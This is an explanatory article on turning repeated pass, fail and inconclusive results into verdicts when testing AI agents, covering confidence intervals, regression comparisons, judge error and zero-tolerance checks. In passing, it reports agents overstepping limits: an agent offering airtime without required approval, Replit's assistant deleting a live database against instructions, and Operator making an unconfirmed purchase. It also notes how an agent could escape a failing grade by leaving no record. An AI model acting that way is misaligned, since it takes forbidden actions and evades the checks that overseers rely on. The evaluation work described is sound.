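# Combining Pass, Fail and Inconclusive Results into One Verdict When Testing Non-Deterministic AI Systems

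## Runs, scenarios and suites: what receives a verdict

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, such as a database, a web browser or an email account, so that it can carry out a task in several steps. Developers test agents much as they test other software. They set up a situation, let the agent work and check the result. Ordinary software mostly gives the same output for the same input, so running a test once is enough. An agent can succeed at a task and then fail at it a minute later even though nothing has changed, so testers repeat each test many times. They then give the test a verdict of pass, fail or, when the results are not enough to decide, inconclusive.

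A development team usually has many such tests and wants one verdict for all of them. The common method is the worst-verdict rule: the collection fails if any test fails, is inconclusive if none fails but at least one is inconclusive, and passes only if every test passes. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, March 2026) states this rule for AI agents as part of a framework for checking whether an agent has got worse after a change.

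The rule's meaning depends on what counts as a test and what counts as a failure. A *run* is one execution of the agent on one test input, and it ends as a success or a failure. A *scenario* is one test. It consists of an input, the properties the tester expects of the agent's behaviour, and an *evaluator* that judges each run. The evaluator can be a coded check, a language model or a person. A *suite* is the fixed collection of scenarios that gets a single verdict.

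### Why the same agent succeeds and then fails

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in simulated offices. In one task, the agent is a television programming director who may not offer an advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. The best agent in the study got everything right in one of its three runs. In the other two, it offered the airtime without approval, and in one of these it then tried to take the offer back.

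Such runs involve chance at several points, starting with the language model. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally drawing each at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Output can vary between runs even at temperature zero, where the model should always take the most likely token. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, half at temperature zero, and found that scores varied at that setting too. Servers round their arithmetic slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which requests they process together, and this can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

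A single token can change whether a run passes or fails. Bjarnason and colleagues traced two runs at temperature zero in which the system had to add a feature to the same web software. The text of the two runs was identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run continued with a plan to "search" for the relevant code and the other with a plan to "check" it. In the first run, the system looked inside a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it looked through the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

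The agent's surroundings also vary between runs. In customer-service tests, a second language model often plays the customer. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) has this simulated customer write each message in response to the agent's last reply, so a small difference in wording can lead to a different conversation. Testers can reduce variation by resetting the environment before each run. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gives each attempt a fresh copy of the business records, so that a refund from one run is not still on the books when the next begins. Even after a reset, the desktop tests in *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) began with different screenshots each time because clocks, notifications and web content had changed. Some failures are also due more to the test environment than to the agent. In the cybersecurity part of the *International joint testing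 exercise*, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its counterparts abroad, two models hit faults in their virtual machines on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed.

Finally, the evaluator may give different verdicts on the same output. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had judge models compare the same pairs of answers ten times, at temperature zero and with the model version fixed. The main judge changed about 5% of its verdicts between repeats, and the rate ranged from 0.13% to 9.7% across judges and candidate answers. Coded checks are much more consistent. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) re-ran the graders of 108 tasks five times on the same saved output, and no verdict changed.

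A consistent evaluator can still be wrong, and repetition does not correct its errors. In the international exercise, the two judge models disagreed with human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases, mostly by being more lenient. Bhardwaj treats agent and evaluator as one random process, which simplifies the statistics but means that the resulting success rate measures how often that particular evaluator passes the agent.

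### How many results change between identical runs

Most benchmarks give each task a verdict based on a single run, so repeating the whole benchmark shows how many verdicts change. Banerjee and colleagues did this with 555 customer-management tasks. Their best system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, succeeded on 480 tasks in both the second and third rounds. Between those rounds, 30 tasks changed verdict, but the total stayed the same because 15 changed in each direction. Over all three rounds, 434 tasks (78.2%) succeeded every time, compared with an average of 85.5% per round.

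*ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate web pages, shows the same cancelling-out on a larger scale. GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in two consecutive runs, although 17.3% of the tasks changed their result. Sediqin and colleagues analysed public leaderboard runs of five recent agents, each of which attempted 66 command-line tasks five times. Between 27% and 42% of the tasks, depending on the agent, produced both successes and failures. The proportion was lower for the particle-physics software tasks in *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), where 49 of 280 combinations of model and task changed their result at least once in five runs.

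These percentages are not directly comparable, because more repeats give a task more chances to change result. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of runs of every task. Two rounds will disagree on about 18% of the tasks, and five rounds will show at least one disagreement on about 41%, even though the agent is equally reliable in both cases. The estimates are also noisy. Sediqin and colleagues measured Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two campaigns and found that 25% of tasks varied in one and 46% in the other, although the second campaign used tasks from the first.

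How much a result varies between runs depends on the agent and the task, and a tester does not know in advance how stable a given task will be. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra got the same score in all five runs on 48 of 50 desktop tasks. Results on hard business tasks seem to be less stable. Li and colleagues ran 507 such tasks 20 times each, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs but succeeded all 20 times on only 47.5% of the tasks. The best agent in Barres and colleagues' results solved 84.0% of tasks at least once in three runs, but only 50.0% all three times.

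A single run provides little evidence of how reliable an agent is. Suppose one agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time and another 80% of the time, and only the first is good enough to release. Either agent will probably succeed on a single run, so one success barely helps to distinguish them. Over 200 runs, the first will succeed about 180 times and the second about 160 times, which is usually a large enough difference to tell them apart.

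### Three levels at which results are combined

For example, a customer-support agent for an online shop might have a test suite of 20 scenarios. In one, a customer wants a refund for part of an order, and the agent must find the right item, check that it qualifies, ask for any missing confirmation and change only that item's record. The tester runs each scenario 200 times, for 4,000 runs in total, and requires a success rate of at least 0.85 on every scenario. This is a demanding threshold, since customer support was the hardest of the nine business areas that Banerjee and colleagues tested, with an average success rate of 56% across sixteen models.

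The results are combined three times on the way to a release:

- **Runs into a scenario verdict.** The 200 successes and failures of the refund scenario become one pass, fail or inconclusive.
- **Scenario verdicts into a suite verdict.** The 20 scenario verdicts become one verdict for the suite. This is the level at which the worst-verdict rule operates.
- **Suite verdict into a decision.** The shop releases the agent, blocks it or sends the case to a person for review. The step that does this is the *release gate*.

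Some results are also combined within a run. Barres et al., Banerjee et al. and Li et al. all attach several checks to a task and count a run as a success only if every check passes. The evaluator combines these checks before any runs are counted.

Much of the confusion about whether "any single failure" should make an agent fail comes from not saying whether the failure is of a run or a scenario. Under the worst-verdict rule, it is a failed scenario, which is a judgement on 200 runs. The support agent could fail 20 of its 200 runs in each of the 20 scenarios, 400 failed runs in total, and the suite would still pass.

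Failing a scenario whenever any of its runs fails would be far stricter. An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs has less than one chance in a billion of passing 200 in a row. Even an agent that succeeds on 99.9% of runs would fail a 200-run scenario about 18% of the time.

The harsh version makes sense for some requirements. In *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025) separate judging a single run from judging many runs together, and argue that the way of combining runs should depend on the property under test. If a response must follow a given data format, they would allow no violation in any run; if it should be polite, a majority of polite runs could be enough. They examined three popular open-source testing tools and found that all three treated repeated runs of the same input as separate results, with no method for combining them.

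### Pass rates and the ways a verdict can be wrong

The *pass rate*, written p, is the probability that a run of a scenario succeeds. Testers can't observe p directly, so they estimate it from runs. If the refund scenario succeeds in 180 of 200 runs, the observed share, 0.90, is an estimate of p. The *threshold*, written θ, is the lowest pass rate the tester will accept, here 0.85.

An agent whose true pass rate is below the threshold can still score above it by luck, so an estimate above the threshold is not enough for a pass. A *confidence interval* gives a range of pass rates that fit the observed runs. If the whole test were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the usual 95% intervals would contain the true pass rate. For 180 successes in 200 runs, the interval is 0.851 to 0.934. With the same share of successes in only 50 runs (45 of 50), it widens to about 0.79 to 0.96.

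Bhardwaj's scenario verdict compares this interval with the threshold. The scenario passes if the whole interval lies at or above θ, fails if the whole interval lies below θ, and is inconclusive if θ falls inside. For the support agent this works out to a pass from 180 successes upwards, a fail at 160 or fewer, and an inconclusive result in between. The tester sees only the count, but it is possible to calculate how often each verdict will come up for a given true pass rate:

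| True pass rate | Fail | Inconclusive | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 96% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 53% | 47% | under 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 3.4% | 94.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.90 | under 0.1% | 44% | 56% |

A *false failure* is a fail verdict on a scenario or suite that meets its requirement. A scenario with a true pass rate of exactly 0.85 is only just acceptable, and it gets a false failure 3.4% of the time. A *false pass* is a pass verdict on a scenario or suite that does not meet its requirement. If the true rate is just below 0.85, the chance of a false pass is about 2.5%, and it falls quickly as the agent gets worse.

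*Power* is the probability that a test detects a shortfall of a stated size. Any statement of power has to include that size, because power changes with it. The support agent's test has 96% power against a shortfall of ten percentage points (a true rate of 0.75) but only 53% against one of five points. Smaller differences take more runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, at the typical variation in their data and with 80% power, detecting a two-point improvement takes nine repetitions of a coding benchmark per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

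Bhardwaj sets power equal to one minus the probability of a false pass. That holds when a test can only pass or fail, but power can be lower when a test can also be inconclusive. In the row for 0.80, the test almost never gives a false pass, but it misses the shortfall nearly half the time because the result is inconclusive.

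## How repeated runs become one scenario verdict

Bhardwaj's scenario verdict depends on whether a 95% confidence interval lies wholly at or above the threshold θ (pass), wholly below it (fail) or across it (inconclusive). There are several ways to calculate such an interval from a count of successes, and Bhardwaj uses the Wilson interval, named after the statistician who published it in 1927. If a share p̂ of n runs succeeds, the interval extends by a half-width on either side of a centre, where

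centre = [ p̂ + z²/(2n) ] ÷ [ 1 + z²/n ]

half-width = z × √[ p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ] ÷ [ 1 + z²/n ]

and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

Suppose the online shop's support agent succeeds on 90% of its runs in the refund scenario, where the threshold is 0.85. The verdict then depends on how many runs there were:

| Runs | Successes | Wilson interval | Verdict | Fewest successes that pass | Most successes that fail |
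|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 0.786 to 0.957 | Inconclusive | 48 | 37 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.826 to 0.945 | Inconclusive | 92 | 78 |
| 200 | 180 | 0.851 to 0.934 | Pass | 180 | 160 |

Bhardwaj works through the same three cases and reaches the same verdicts, but reports slightly different intervals (for example, 0.789 to 0.958 for 50 runs).

A shortcut gives the last two columns. The lower end of the interval reaches θ exactly when the observed share exceeds θ by z × √[θ(1 − θ)/n]. For a threshold of 0.85, this margin is 9.9 percentage points with 50 runs, 7.0 with 100 and 4.9 with 200. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. At this threshold, the margin with 21 runs or fewer is so wide that the result is inconclusive even if every run passes.

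So a tester who sets the threshold at 0.85 in practice requires a true pass rate noticeably above 0.85, and the number of runs determines how far above. An agent with a true pass rate of 0.90 has a 56% chance of a pass verdict with 200 runs, and needs about 360 runs for an 80% chance. These figures assume the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. Sequential testing, which checks results as they come in and can stop early, needs its own stopping rules.

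### Why the Wilson interval, and what it assumes

Most textbooks give a simpler interval, p̂ ± 1.96 × √[p̂(1 − p̂)/n], but it is badly inaccurate when nearly every run succeeds. If an agent succeeds on 20 runs out of 20, the simple interval shrinks to the single point 1.0 and the scenario passes. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0.839 to 1.0, so the verdict is inconclusive.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with known success rates and measured how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and intervals from a simple Bayesian model did well at all sizes. The "exact" Clopper-Pearson interval was wider than necessary, which would mean more inconclusive verdicts in a scenario test.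 *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for success-or-failure data, after comparing methods on simulated and real evaluation results.

All of these intervals assume that the runs are independent and share one pass rate. Bhardwaj notes that this assumption can fail if, for example, a model provider returns a stored answer to a repeated request or updates the model partway through the test. One suggested remedy is to vary the temperature between runs. But Bhardwaj's definition of an agent includes its temperature setting, so runs at different temperatures test different agents, and their average pass rate may not describe any of them.

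Correlated runs also provide less information than the same number of independent runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the standard correction to tests that try to provoke harmful output. The correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each group and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same group. The result is roughly the equivalent number of independent runs. Suppose the shop does its 200 runs in batches of ten, and runs in the same batch have a correlation of 0.1 because they share a server and a time of day. The 200 runs are then worth about 105 independent runs, so 180 successes should no longer be enough to pass.

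### Comparing a new version with the old one

A fixed threshold does not show whether a change has made an agent worse. Suppose the shop rewrites the agent's instructions. The old version succeeded on 192 of 200 runs, and the new one succeeds on 180. The new version passes the threshold of 0.85, but it fails about two and a half times as often as the old one.

For this case Bhardwaj defines a second verdict, which compares the new version with a baseline. It uses a *p-value*, here the probability of seeing a drop at least this large if the new version were really no worse. The tester chooses a cut-off α for the p-value (usually 0.05), the smallest drop δ that matters, and the power the test should have against a drop of that size. The verdict is then:

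- **Fail** if the p-value is below α and the observed drop is at least δ.
- **Pass** if the p-value is α or higher and the test had the required power.
- **Inconclusive** in all other cases.

In the shop's case the p-value is about 0.01 and the drop is six points. If the shop cares about drops of five points or more, the new version fails.

The power condition prevents a bad change from passing just because the test was small. Suppose the shop had run each version only 20 times, with 19 successes for the old one and 16 for the new. The drop is 15 points, but the p-value is about 0.08, so the drop could be due to chance. A rule that failed only significant drops would pass the new version. Under Bhardwaj's rule, the result is inconclusive because 20 runs give the test little power to detect a real drop.

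Having enough power takes a lot of runs. For a cut-off of 0.05 and 90% power, Bhardwaj's formula for the number of runs of each version is

n ≥ (1.645 + 1.282)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] ÷ δ²

where p₁ is the old pass rate and p₂ is the old rate minus δ. If the old version succeeds 90% of the time, detecting a drop to 80% takes 215 runs of each version, and detecting a drop to 85% takes 746. With 200 runs each, the shop would fall just short even for the ten-point drop. A new version that did exactly as well as the old one would still come out inconclusive.

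This definition can leave a scenario inconclusive no matter how many runs the shop adds. Suppose the true drop is six points and the shop only cares about drops of ten or more. With enough runs, the p-value will fall below 0.05, which rules out a pass, while the observed drop will settle near six points, which rules out a fail. The verdict stays inconclusive even though the shop now knows quite precisely that the agent got worse by an amount it had decided to tolerate. A better rule would pass the new version once the whole confidence interval for the drop lay below δ.

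Bhardwaj's experiments do not show how well the comparison works in practice. The main experiment compared testing methods on four models, but every model succeeded on all its runs, so there was no drop in pass rate to detect.

### Acts that must never happen

Some acts are unacceptable however rarely they happen. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from agents already in use. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without asking the user to confirm. Rabanser and colleagues leave such violations out of their overall reliability score and treat them as a separate hard constraint. They argue that an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

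In the refund scenario, the agent must never change another customer's record. The Wilson rule can't express this requirement because Bhardwaj requires θ to be less than 1. Even if θ were set to 1, the rule could never pass an agent, because no number of clean runs would bring the lower end of the interval up to 1. A single bad run would push the upper end below 1 and fail the agent.

A workable rule is that one bad run fails the scenario, and a clean record passes it only if there are enough runs to rule out a stated rate of bad runs. If an agent corrupts a customer record in 1% of conversations, the chance of n clean runs in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which is 13% for the shop's 200 runs. The chance drops below 5% at 299 runs, so it takes 299 clean runs to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Kaur gives the figure for a rate below 0.1% as 2,995. As an approximation, n clean runs rule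 out rates above 3/n at the same confidence, so the shop's 200 runs show only that the rate is below about 1.5%.

The first part of the rule is right when the requirement is "never", since one bad run proves that the agent can violate it. When the requirement is only that the rate stay below some limit, the same rule is too strict, and it gets stricter as the number of runs grows. An agent that goes wrong once in a thousand runs has a tenth of the failure rate that a 1% limit allows, yet it would fail a 2,995-run test 95% of the time. A single bad run can even be evidence for a lower failure rate. Kaur compares two possible rates of harmful output, 1% and 0.5%, in a test with 520 prompts. Exactly one harmful output is nearly seven times as likely at the lower rate, because at 1% there should have been about five.

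When a scenario limits the rate of bad runs, a tester can allow one bad run by doing more runs. Claiming a rate below 1% then takes 473 runs instead of 299. The tester has to choose between these plans before starting. If the tester plans 299 runs, sees one bad run and only then extends the test to 473, an agent with a true rate of 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing rather than 5%.

A clean test record is also weaker evidence about prolonged use than about a single run. If just 0.5% of conversations corrupt a record, 10,000 conversations will produce about 50 corrupted records. The risk is harder to work out when an agent can build on earlier attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) studied tests of dangerous multi-stage tasks, where the evaluator starts the agent at each stage and records whether it completes that stage. In their example,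 the agent fails all ten runs at each of four stages. They used these results to ask how many attempts the agent could make in the real world before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Published results for agents often use *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k*, the probability that all k succeed. For an agent with pass rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a pass@3 of 98% and a pass^3 of 42%.

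Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k when one good result is enough and pass^k when users need the agent to work every time. A programmer who can run ten attempts at a bug fix and keep one that passes the tests cares about pass@10. The shop's customers each get one attempt at their refund, so a high pass@10 doesn't help them.

Testers usually estimate both measures from more than k runs. In the formulas given by Bjarnason and colleagues, the estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, and the estimate of pass@k is the share that contain at least one. Suppose an agent succeeds on four runs out of five. There are ten ways to pick three of the five runs, and four of them avoid the failed run, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the observed success rate of 0.8 would give 51%, but this method overestimates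 pass^3 on average. The estimate of pass@3 is 100%, since any three of the runs include a success, but the next three runs could still all fail. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes in this way between groups drawn from past runs and k future attempts.

The gap between the two measures is large for current models. Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times per task. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.4% of tasks but all 20 times on only 10.9%, with an average success rate of 51.7%. Kimi-K3, also open-weight, averaged 57.4% and succeeded every time on 17.6% of tasks. Claude Opus 5's average of 66.5% was not far above Kimi-K3's, but it succeeded every time on 47.5% of tasks, more than two and a half times Kimi-K3's share.

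These differences come from how each model's successes are spread over the tasks. If Claude Opus 5 had succeeded 66.5% of the time on every task, it would almost never have managed 20 in a row. Its failures must be concentrated in tasks that it usually fails, while Qwen's are spread across tasks that it sometimes gets right. An average over the whole suite hides this, which is a reason to give each scenario its own verdict. Within one scenario, though, pass^k gives no information beyond the pass rate, so requiring a pass rate of 0.85 is the same as requiring a pass^5 of 0.44.

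A small gap between pass@k and pass^k shows only that an agent is consistent, and it may be consistently failing. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analysis tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass@3 of 54% and a pass^3 of 31% on the 48 "go" tasks. On the 18 "divert" tasks it failed every attempt, so both scores were zero. A score of zero over many runs may also mean the scenario is faulty. Anthropic advises checking the task and its grading first when a leading model never succeeds in 100 attempts.

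### When the evaluator is wrong

The calculations so far treat the evaluator's judgement of each run as correct. If it isn't, the interval closes in on the wrong number. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, sets out the standard formula for the effect:

measured rate = (p × share of good runs the judge passes) + ((1 − p) × share of bad runs the judge passes)

Suppose a judge model wrongly fails 5% of good runs and wrongly passes 10% of bad ones. An agent with a true pass rate of 0.90 then gets a measured rate of 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.865. That is still above the shop's threshold, but the scenario's chance of passing with 200 runs falls from 56% to about 9%.

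A lenient judge causes the opposite error. If it wrongly fails only 1% of good runs but wrongly passes 30% of bad ones, an agent with a true pass rate of 0.80 has a measured rate of 0.852. The 200-run test would fail this agent 53% of the time with a perfect judge, but only about 3% of the time with this one. More runs make this worse because the interval narrows around 0.852, and the scenario will eventually pass. Bhardwaj suggests multiplying the probability that the agent is right by the probability that the evaluator is right. This leaves out the bad runs that the judge passes, so it can only lower the measured rate and misses the error a lenient judge causes.

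A tester who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the formula to recover the true pass rate from the measured one. For the first judge, this gives (0.865 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.90. The 0.10 is the share of bad runs the judge passes, and the 0.85 is the share of good runs it passes minus that 0.10. This difference, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to estimate the error rates from a sample of outputs that people have also labelled, and how to build a confidence interval for the corrected rate.

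The correction removes the bias from the estimate but cannot recover the information lost to the judge's mistakes. Even if the shop knew the first judge's error rates exactly and adjusted for them, an agent with a true rate of 0.90 would pass a 200-run scenario only about 31% of the time, compared with 56% under a perfect judge. In practice the error rates are also estimates, which widens the interval further. The lower J is, the more the correction magnifies these uncertainties.

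The judge's error rates can also change with the agent. Fiedler used the judge model Mistral Large to grade two small models on biology questions. Its J was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models, the corrected comparison ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. This matters for the baseline verdict because a new version may write differently from the old one, and its mistakes may be harder for the judge to detect. The tester should have people label a sample from each version.

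Asking the judge several times does not help much. Bhardwaj recommends averaging over repeated evaluations, but this removes only random mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that most mistakes are consistent. On one set of test questions, the errors of repeated votes from the same Qwen3 model had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97, so five votes give little more information than one.

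Requirements that something must never happen are especially sensitive to judge error. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of violation-free runs, a flawless agent will fail a 200-run scenario 87% of the time. If the judge detects only half of the real violations, 299 runs with no reported violation rule out a violation rate above 2%, rather than above 1%. A coded check is safer where one is possible. Li and colleagues compare the business records before and after each run, so they can detect a change to the wrong customer's record even when the agent reports success.

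## The different things an inconclusive result can mean

So far, an inconclusive verdict has mostly meant that there were too few runs to decide, and more runs will usually settle it. But testers use the same word for other situations, in which more runs may achieve nothing:

| What happened | Example in the refund scenario | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| There were too few runs | 170 successes in 200 runs | Run more |
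| The tested situation never came up | The customer leaves before the agent has to ask for confirmation | Steer the conversation or repeat the run |
| The run broke or its record disappeared | The test server crashes halfway | Repair the fault and rerun |
| The evaluator could not decide | The criterion asks for a "prompt" refund | Fix the criterion or grade again |
| Test configurations disagree | The agent passes in English and fails in German | Report the split |

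A whole scenario can be inconclusive because it had too few runs or because its results differed between configurations. In the other three cases, a single run neither succeeds nor fails, so the count used to decide the scenario's verdict is missing a result.

Doing more runs may not resolve an inconclusive result either. If the agent's true pass rate is exactly at the threshold, the share of inconclusive tests stays near 94% even with 2,000 runs, so the shop should decide in advance how many runs it is willing to pay for.

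### A path on which the tested property never comes up

"Inconclusive" originally had a narrower meaning in the testing of communication systems. The tester starts from a *test purpose*, which describes the exchange of messages that the test should bring about. *Formal Test Purposes and The Validity of Test Cases* (Deussen and Tobies, 2002) gives the example of a system that receives a message on two ports and replies on both. The system passes if it replies on one particular port first, and fails if it replies on that port second. A finished test can also end in a third verdict, "inconc", while a test still in progress has the value "none". TTCN-3, a standard language for writing such tests, also has the "inconc" verdict.

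Testers need an inconclusive verdict because some systems can choose between several correct behaviours. In *Off-line Test Selection with Test Purposes for Non-deterministic Timed Automata*, Bertrand, Jéron and colleagues (2012) describe a system that takes one of two internal steps, which the tester cannot see. After the first it may wait before replying, and after the second it immediately replies twice. Suppose the tester wants to examine the delayed replies, but the system takes the second step. The system has done nothing wrong, so the test should not fail it, but the test has also produced no evidence about delayed replies that would justify a pass.

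With an AI agent, such detours often come from the simulated customer. The shop may want to know whether the agent asks for confirmation when an order contains two similar items, but in some runs the customer loses patience and leaves before the question arises. The shop can repeat these runs or, better, instruct the simulated customer to stay and to name the item ambiguously. Barres and colleagues check after every run that the scripted events happened as written, and discard the run if, for example, a simulated colleague changed a line it had to send word for word. Such checks are needed because simulated people make mistakes. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) reports an audit of 1,910 exchanges with a simulated user, in which 11% of the user's decisions were wrong.

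The agent's behavior can also prevent the situation from arising. In some of the consumer study's email tasks, the hazard appears only after the agent writes to another person, and in a few runs the agent never wrote. The study treats this as an outcome of the agent's behavior, not a fault in the setup. *EnvOS* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, likewise keeps runs in which the agent never opens an available notice. If testers replaced such runs until the agent met the hazard, the results would describe only runs in which the agent chose to take the step that leads to it.

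Keeping the run does not make it a success, because an agent that does nothing will break very few rules. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on structural engineering, and some of its scenarios contain incomplete or contradictory requests. In these scenarios, the agent should stop without calculating anything. A crashed agent would do the same, so to succeed the agent must also ask for the missing information or explain the problem.

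### Crashes, timeouts and lost records

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes an evaluation system that recorded a network outage as 109 failed tasks. The system now records such cases as inconclusive. An outage provides no evidence about the model, so the remedy is to repair the fault and repeat the run.

Repeating only the last step can do harm. If the connection drops just after the agent sends a refund, repeating that step could send the money a second time. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, retries failed connections but never automatically repeats an action with consequences.

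The agent causes some crashes. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, replaces runs interrupted by infrastructure faults, but counts a run as a failure if the agent makes it exceed its memory or time limit.

A result recorded only as "timeout" may mean that the agent got stuck in a loop or that the model provider was slow. Barres and colleagues reduce this ambiguity with a simulated clock. Each model turn advances the clock by 30 seconds, however long the servers take, so an agent misses a deadline mainly through its own choices. They also stop the agent after two hours of real time and grade whatever it has done by then. Only 21 of 5,947 graded runs reached that limit, and 18 of those failed.

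EnvOS specified how to treat each kind of event before testing began. Seven kinds, such as an unreadable application or a faulty scorer, lead to a replacement run. An agent that uses all 48 of its actions without succeeding fails. Setting these rules in advance matters because a tester who already knows the result can usually find a technical excuse for an unwelcome one.

### An evaluator that cannot decide

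The judge model in the study by Barres and colleagues can mark a check "undecidable", but it must give one of two reasons. Either the run lacks the evidence to settle the claim, or the claim is too vague or contradicts itself.

Vagueness is a fault in the test, and 200 more runs would only produce more undecidable results. If the shop requires a "prompt" refund, it has to define "prompt", for example as within three messages of the customer's confirmation. It should then grade every run again, because the new definition may also change verdicts that seemed clear. It can do this without running the agent again if it has kept adequate records. Barres and colleagues save the final state of every mailbox, file and calendar, and a record of what each participant did, so they can regrade an old run against a corrected criterion.

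Sometimes the criterion is clear enough but the evaluators disagree. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, most inconclusive gradings came from disagreements between two graders. The study did not repeat these runs, and left them out of its scores unless the graders had recorded a violation anyway. Another grader or a person could settle many such cases with little extra work.

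### Configurations that disagree

Suppose the shop runs the refund scenario 200 times each in English and German, and the agent succeeds 190 times in English and 150 times in German. The pooled result is 340 successes in 400 runs, or exactly 85%, which is inconclusive. But with 200 runs per language, the agent clearly passes in English and clearly fails in German, and more runs would only confirm the difference.

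The useful report is therefore "passes in English, fails in German". If the shop makes each language a separate scenario, the German failure will count in the suite verdict. A majority vote has the same weakness when two configurations pass and two fail, because "inconclusive" doesn't show which two failed.

Differences of this size do occur. In the interactive scenarios of Qin and colleagues, agents succeeded in 87.3% of runs with English prompts and 77.9% with Chinese prompts. Language may not explain the whole gap, since the wording and mix of scenarios also differed.

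### When a check does not apply

A check is inconclusive if it should have produced an answer but did not. It is "not applicable" if the scenario never called for an answer, which can be determined from the scenario's definition before any run. For example, a check for whether the agent asked which of two items the customer meant is not applicable when the order has only one item.

Qin and colleagues have 50 scenarios in which the agent works from an image or a technical drawing. The check on how accurately the agent reconstructs the structure applies to all but three of them. With three runs per scenario, the total for that check is 47 × 3 = 141 per agent, even if some results are missing. If the tester instead used the available evidence to decide whether the check applied, a crashed run would count as "not applicable" and drop out of the total.

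*Relic* (2026), a study of groups of agents, makes the same separation in its data. It uses "NA" for a meaningless rate, such as one with a denominator of zero, and a separate error status for broken runs. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) examined a system without this separation, where a product's clean record could mean either that the checks had found no problem or that they had never run. The study recommends recording one of three values for each check: it found a problem, it ran without finding one, or it did not run.

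### Three policies for evidence that the agent failed to leave

Testers also need a rule for missing evidence that the agent should have supplied. Suppose the support agent must record each refund in the order log, and the evaluator compares the log with the payment. In some runs the agent issues the refund but leaves the log empty. Three policies from 2026 treat this case differently.

Qin and colleagues record each check as pass, fail, inapplicable or unavailable. "Unavailable" covers timeouts, missing records and output that the evaluator cannot read. If the scenario requires a check and its result is unavailable, the run counts as unsuccessful and stays in the total. The agent with the empty log therefore fails, as it should. But an agent can also fail because the evaluator's own software broke. Qin and colleagues carried out 88 reruns for infrastructure faults, alongside 4,950 scored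 results. They published the number of reruns but not the causes, so outsiders cannot check whether they reran any failures that an agent had caused.

Under the policy of Barres and colleagues, the outcome depends on how the test's author worded the check. If the check is "the agent records the refund", the empty log shows that it did not, and the run fails. If the check is "the recorded amount matches the payment", the judge may find too little evidence to decide. The whole run then has no score until someone fixes the claim or grades the run again, so an agent could avoid a failure by leaving no record. The instructions to the judge limit this risk by reserving "undecidable" for claims it cannot settle. Taken literally, though, the policy also removes a run in which the agent clearly failed another check. The consumer study's rule is better on this point because a recorded violation still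 counts.

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies agents that keep trying until an automatic check accepts their work. The check may return an inconclusive result only if someone called it incorrectly or if one of the test's own protected files, such as its reference data, is missing or unreadable. If a file the agent was supposed to produce is missing or empty, the check must still give a verdict on the work. The test's author lists the protected files before the run, so nobody has to guess after a failure who was responsible for a file.

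Bhardwaj and colleagues adopted this rule after 24 of their checks had broken it. To measure how often the checks accepted bad work, they had run them on 233 altered pieces of work, most of them deliberately broken. In 84 cases the check reported that it could not judge, usually because the work was empty or malformed. Leaving these difficult cases out of the calculation made the rate of wrongly accepted work look perfect.

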